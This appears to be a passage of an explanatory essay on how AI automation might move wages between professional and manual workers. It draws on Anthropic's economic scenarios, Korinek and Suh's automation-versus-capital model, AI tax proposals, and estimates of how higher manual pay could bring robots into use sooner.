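Anthropic asked economists to review a draft and lists the objections it hasn't yet addressed. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. They argued that if customers wanted enough extra legal advice or software, few professionals would need to change occupations, and manual workers would stay scarce. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible in the data.

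Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it shows only roughly what losing a job costs them. A lawyer who becomes an electrician in the model earns an electrician's full pay from the first day, with no apprenticeship. The model also leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres.

More than one reviewer argued that AI could accelerate technological progress much more than the model allows. Even in the model's extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical work. Faster progress would affect the length of the interval if some of it went into robots.

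Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). However, other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### When automation outruns investment

Manual workers' pay could also fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They describe a race between automation and capital, which includes computers, factories and robots. Automation eventually pushes wages down by leaving fewer tasks that need people. Extra capital pushes wages up because workers become scarcer relative to the machines they work with.

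With an elasticity of 0.5, and wages equal to 1 before any automation, their formula becomes

wage = [(1 − a) ÷ (a²/k + (1 − a)²)]²

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do and k is the amount of capital per worker. The table shows the wage for two amounts of capital.

| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage with 10 units of capital | 1 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
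| Wage with 20 units of capital | 1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 3.9 |

With 10 units of capital, wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then fall by three-quarters as automation reaches 90%. They fall because too many people are competing for the few remaining tasks. Keeping wages at 4.7 would require about 22 units of capital.

In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, which resembles the interval, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves many harder ones for people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse even if people save and invest heavily, although faster technological progress could later raise them again.

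This seems to contradict the Anthropic scenarios, in which manual wages rise. The main difference is that Korinek and Suh's basic model has only one kind of worker. A lawyer whose tasks disappear can start plumbing the next day, so lawyers and plumbers always earn the same and their pay falls together. In the Anthropic model, changing occupations is slow, and plumbers' pay rises in the meantime. Plumbers may therefore do best in the early years of the interval, before many former professionals have retrained.

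In the Anthropic model, too, wages depend on investment. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage is 9.2% lower.

### Professionals who want manual jobs

Manual work could eventually pay better than the professional work that remains. If an electrician earns $70,000 and an engineer $100,000, the wage changes in the extreme scenario would bring the electrician's pay to about $93,500 and the engineer's to $88,500, ignoring normal wage growth.

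In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) ask how a government should tax AI when professionals start to consider such a switch. In their model, the best policy before that point is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital, such as machines and buildings. After it, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise both traditional capital and manual labour. A universal basic income wouldn't change this.

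The reversed policy works by raising cognitive pay relative to manual pay. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, so a tax on AI limits that fall. They also assume that traditional capital helps cognitive workers more than manual ones, and that more manual labour makes cognitive labour relatively scarcer.

A government that followed this advice might shorten the interval. The tax on AI would delay the automation of the professions, and the subsidy for machines could bring broad automation forward by making robots cheaper. But the model does not include robots, and a real robot would combine subsidised machinery with taxed AI, so its price might not fall.

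Only some professionals would want to move into manual work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) classifies workers by whether AI can replace them and whether they help build it. In its model, pay falls for workers such as translators and routine programmers, and AI pushes them into other tasks. Engineers and researchers who build AI gain more than the economy as a whole, while doctors, teachers, nurses and many managers gain in line with total output. If this is right, most people moving into manual work would be clerks, translators and programmers, and few would be doctors.

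### Whether higher manual pay brings robots sooner

Suppose a robot can do the work of someone who costs an employer $50,000 a year. With the 34% rise in the extreme scenario, that person would cost about $67,000, so the employer would be willing to pay about a third more for the robot.

Robots also become more expensive to finance, but the effect is smaller. The yearly return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3% in the extreme scenario. For a $100,000 robot that loses a fifth of its value each year, this raises the annual cost by 7%, from $26,500 to $28,300.

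Displaced workers reduce the reward for building robots by competing for manual jobs, which holds down manual pay. A $50,000 manual worker ends up costing $85,000 when hardly anyone leaves cognitive work, but about $60,500 when cognitive employment falls most, so this competition can remove over two-thirds of the pay rise. Manual pay still stays above what it would have been without AI in all three versions. It could fall below that level if people moved between jobs as freely as in Korinek and Suh's model and investment lagged behind.

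Jackson and Kanik cite some evidence from earlier research that employers automate more when workers become scarce and less when they become plentiful.

Suppose a robot can already do a job but costs more than a worker, and its cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows how many years sooner the robot becomes cheaper than the worker if manual pay rises.

| Rise in manual pay | Robot's cost falls 20% a year | Robot's cost falls 5% a year |
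|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 34% | 1.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 70% | 2.4 years | 10.4 years |

Manual workers' pay has little effect on when their work is automated if robots get cheaper quickly, but it matters more if prices fall slowly. In either case, the robot has to be able to do the job. Higher pay for manual work can attract investment in more engineers and gear factories, but it can't do much to speed up durability tests.

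Investors would also consider wages in later years, because a company that plans a robot factory in 2030 will sell most of its robots in the mid-2030s. By then, more former professionals may have retrained, and in the Anthropic model the two groups eventually earn the same wage. If investors expect manual pay to end up nearer the average, which is about 10% higher in the extreme scenario, they have much less reason to build robots than if they expected the 34% rise to last.

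Robot makers may also struggle to raise money at first. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh find that after a sudden burst of automation, computing power earns more than any other kind of capital. All new investment goes into it until it is no longer scarce. Money that would have paid for robot factories could therefore go to data centres, even while manual workers are expensive. However, owners of capital would have more to invest, since their income is 81% higher in Anthropic's extreme scenario than it would be without AI.

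The scarcity of manual workers probably shortens the interval on balance, even after some professionals have moved into manual jobs. Unless robot prices fall slowly, the effect is likely to be a few years at most, much less than the 40-year difference between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts. The interval could instead lengthen if displaced workers retrained quickly and investors kept putting money into data centres, because employers could then hire people cheaply for work that robots might otherwise have done.
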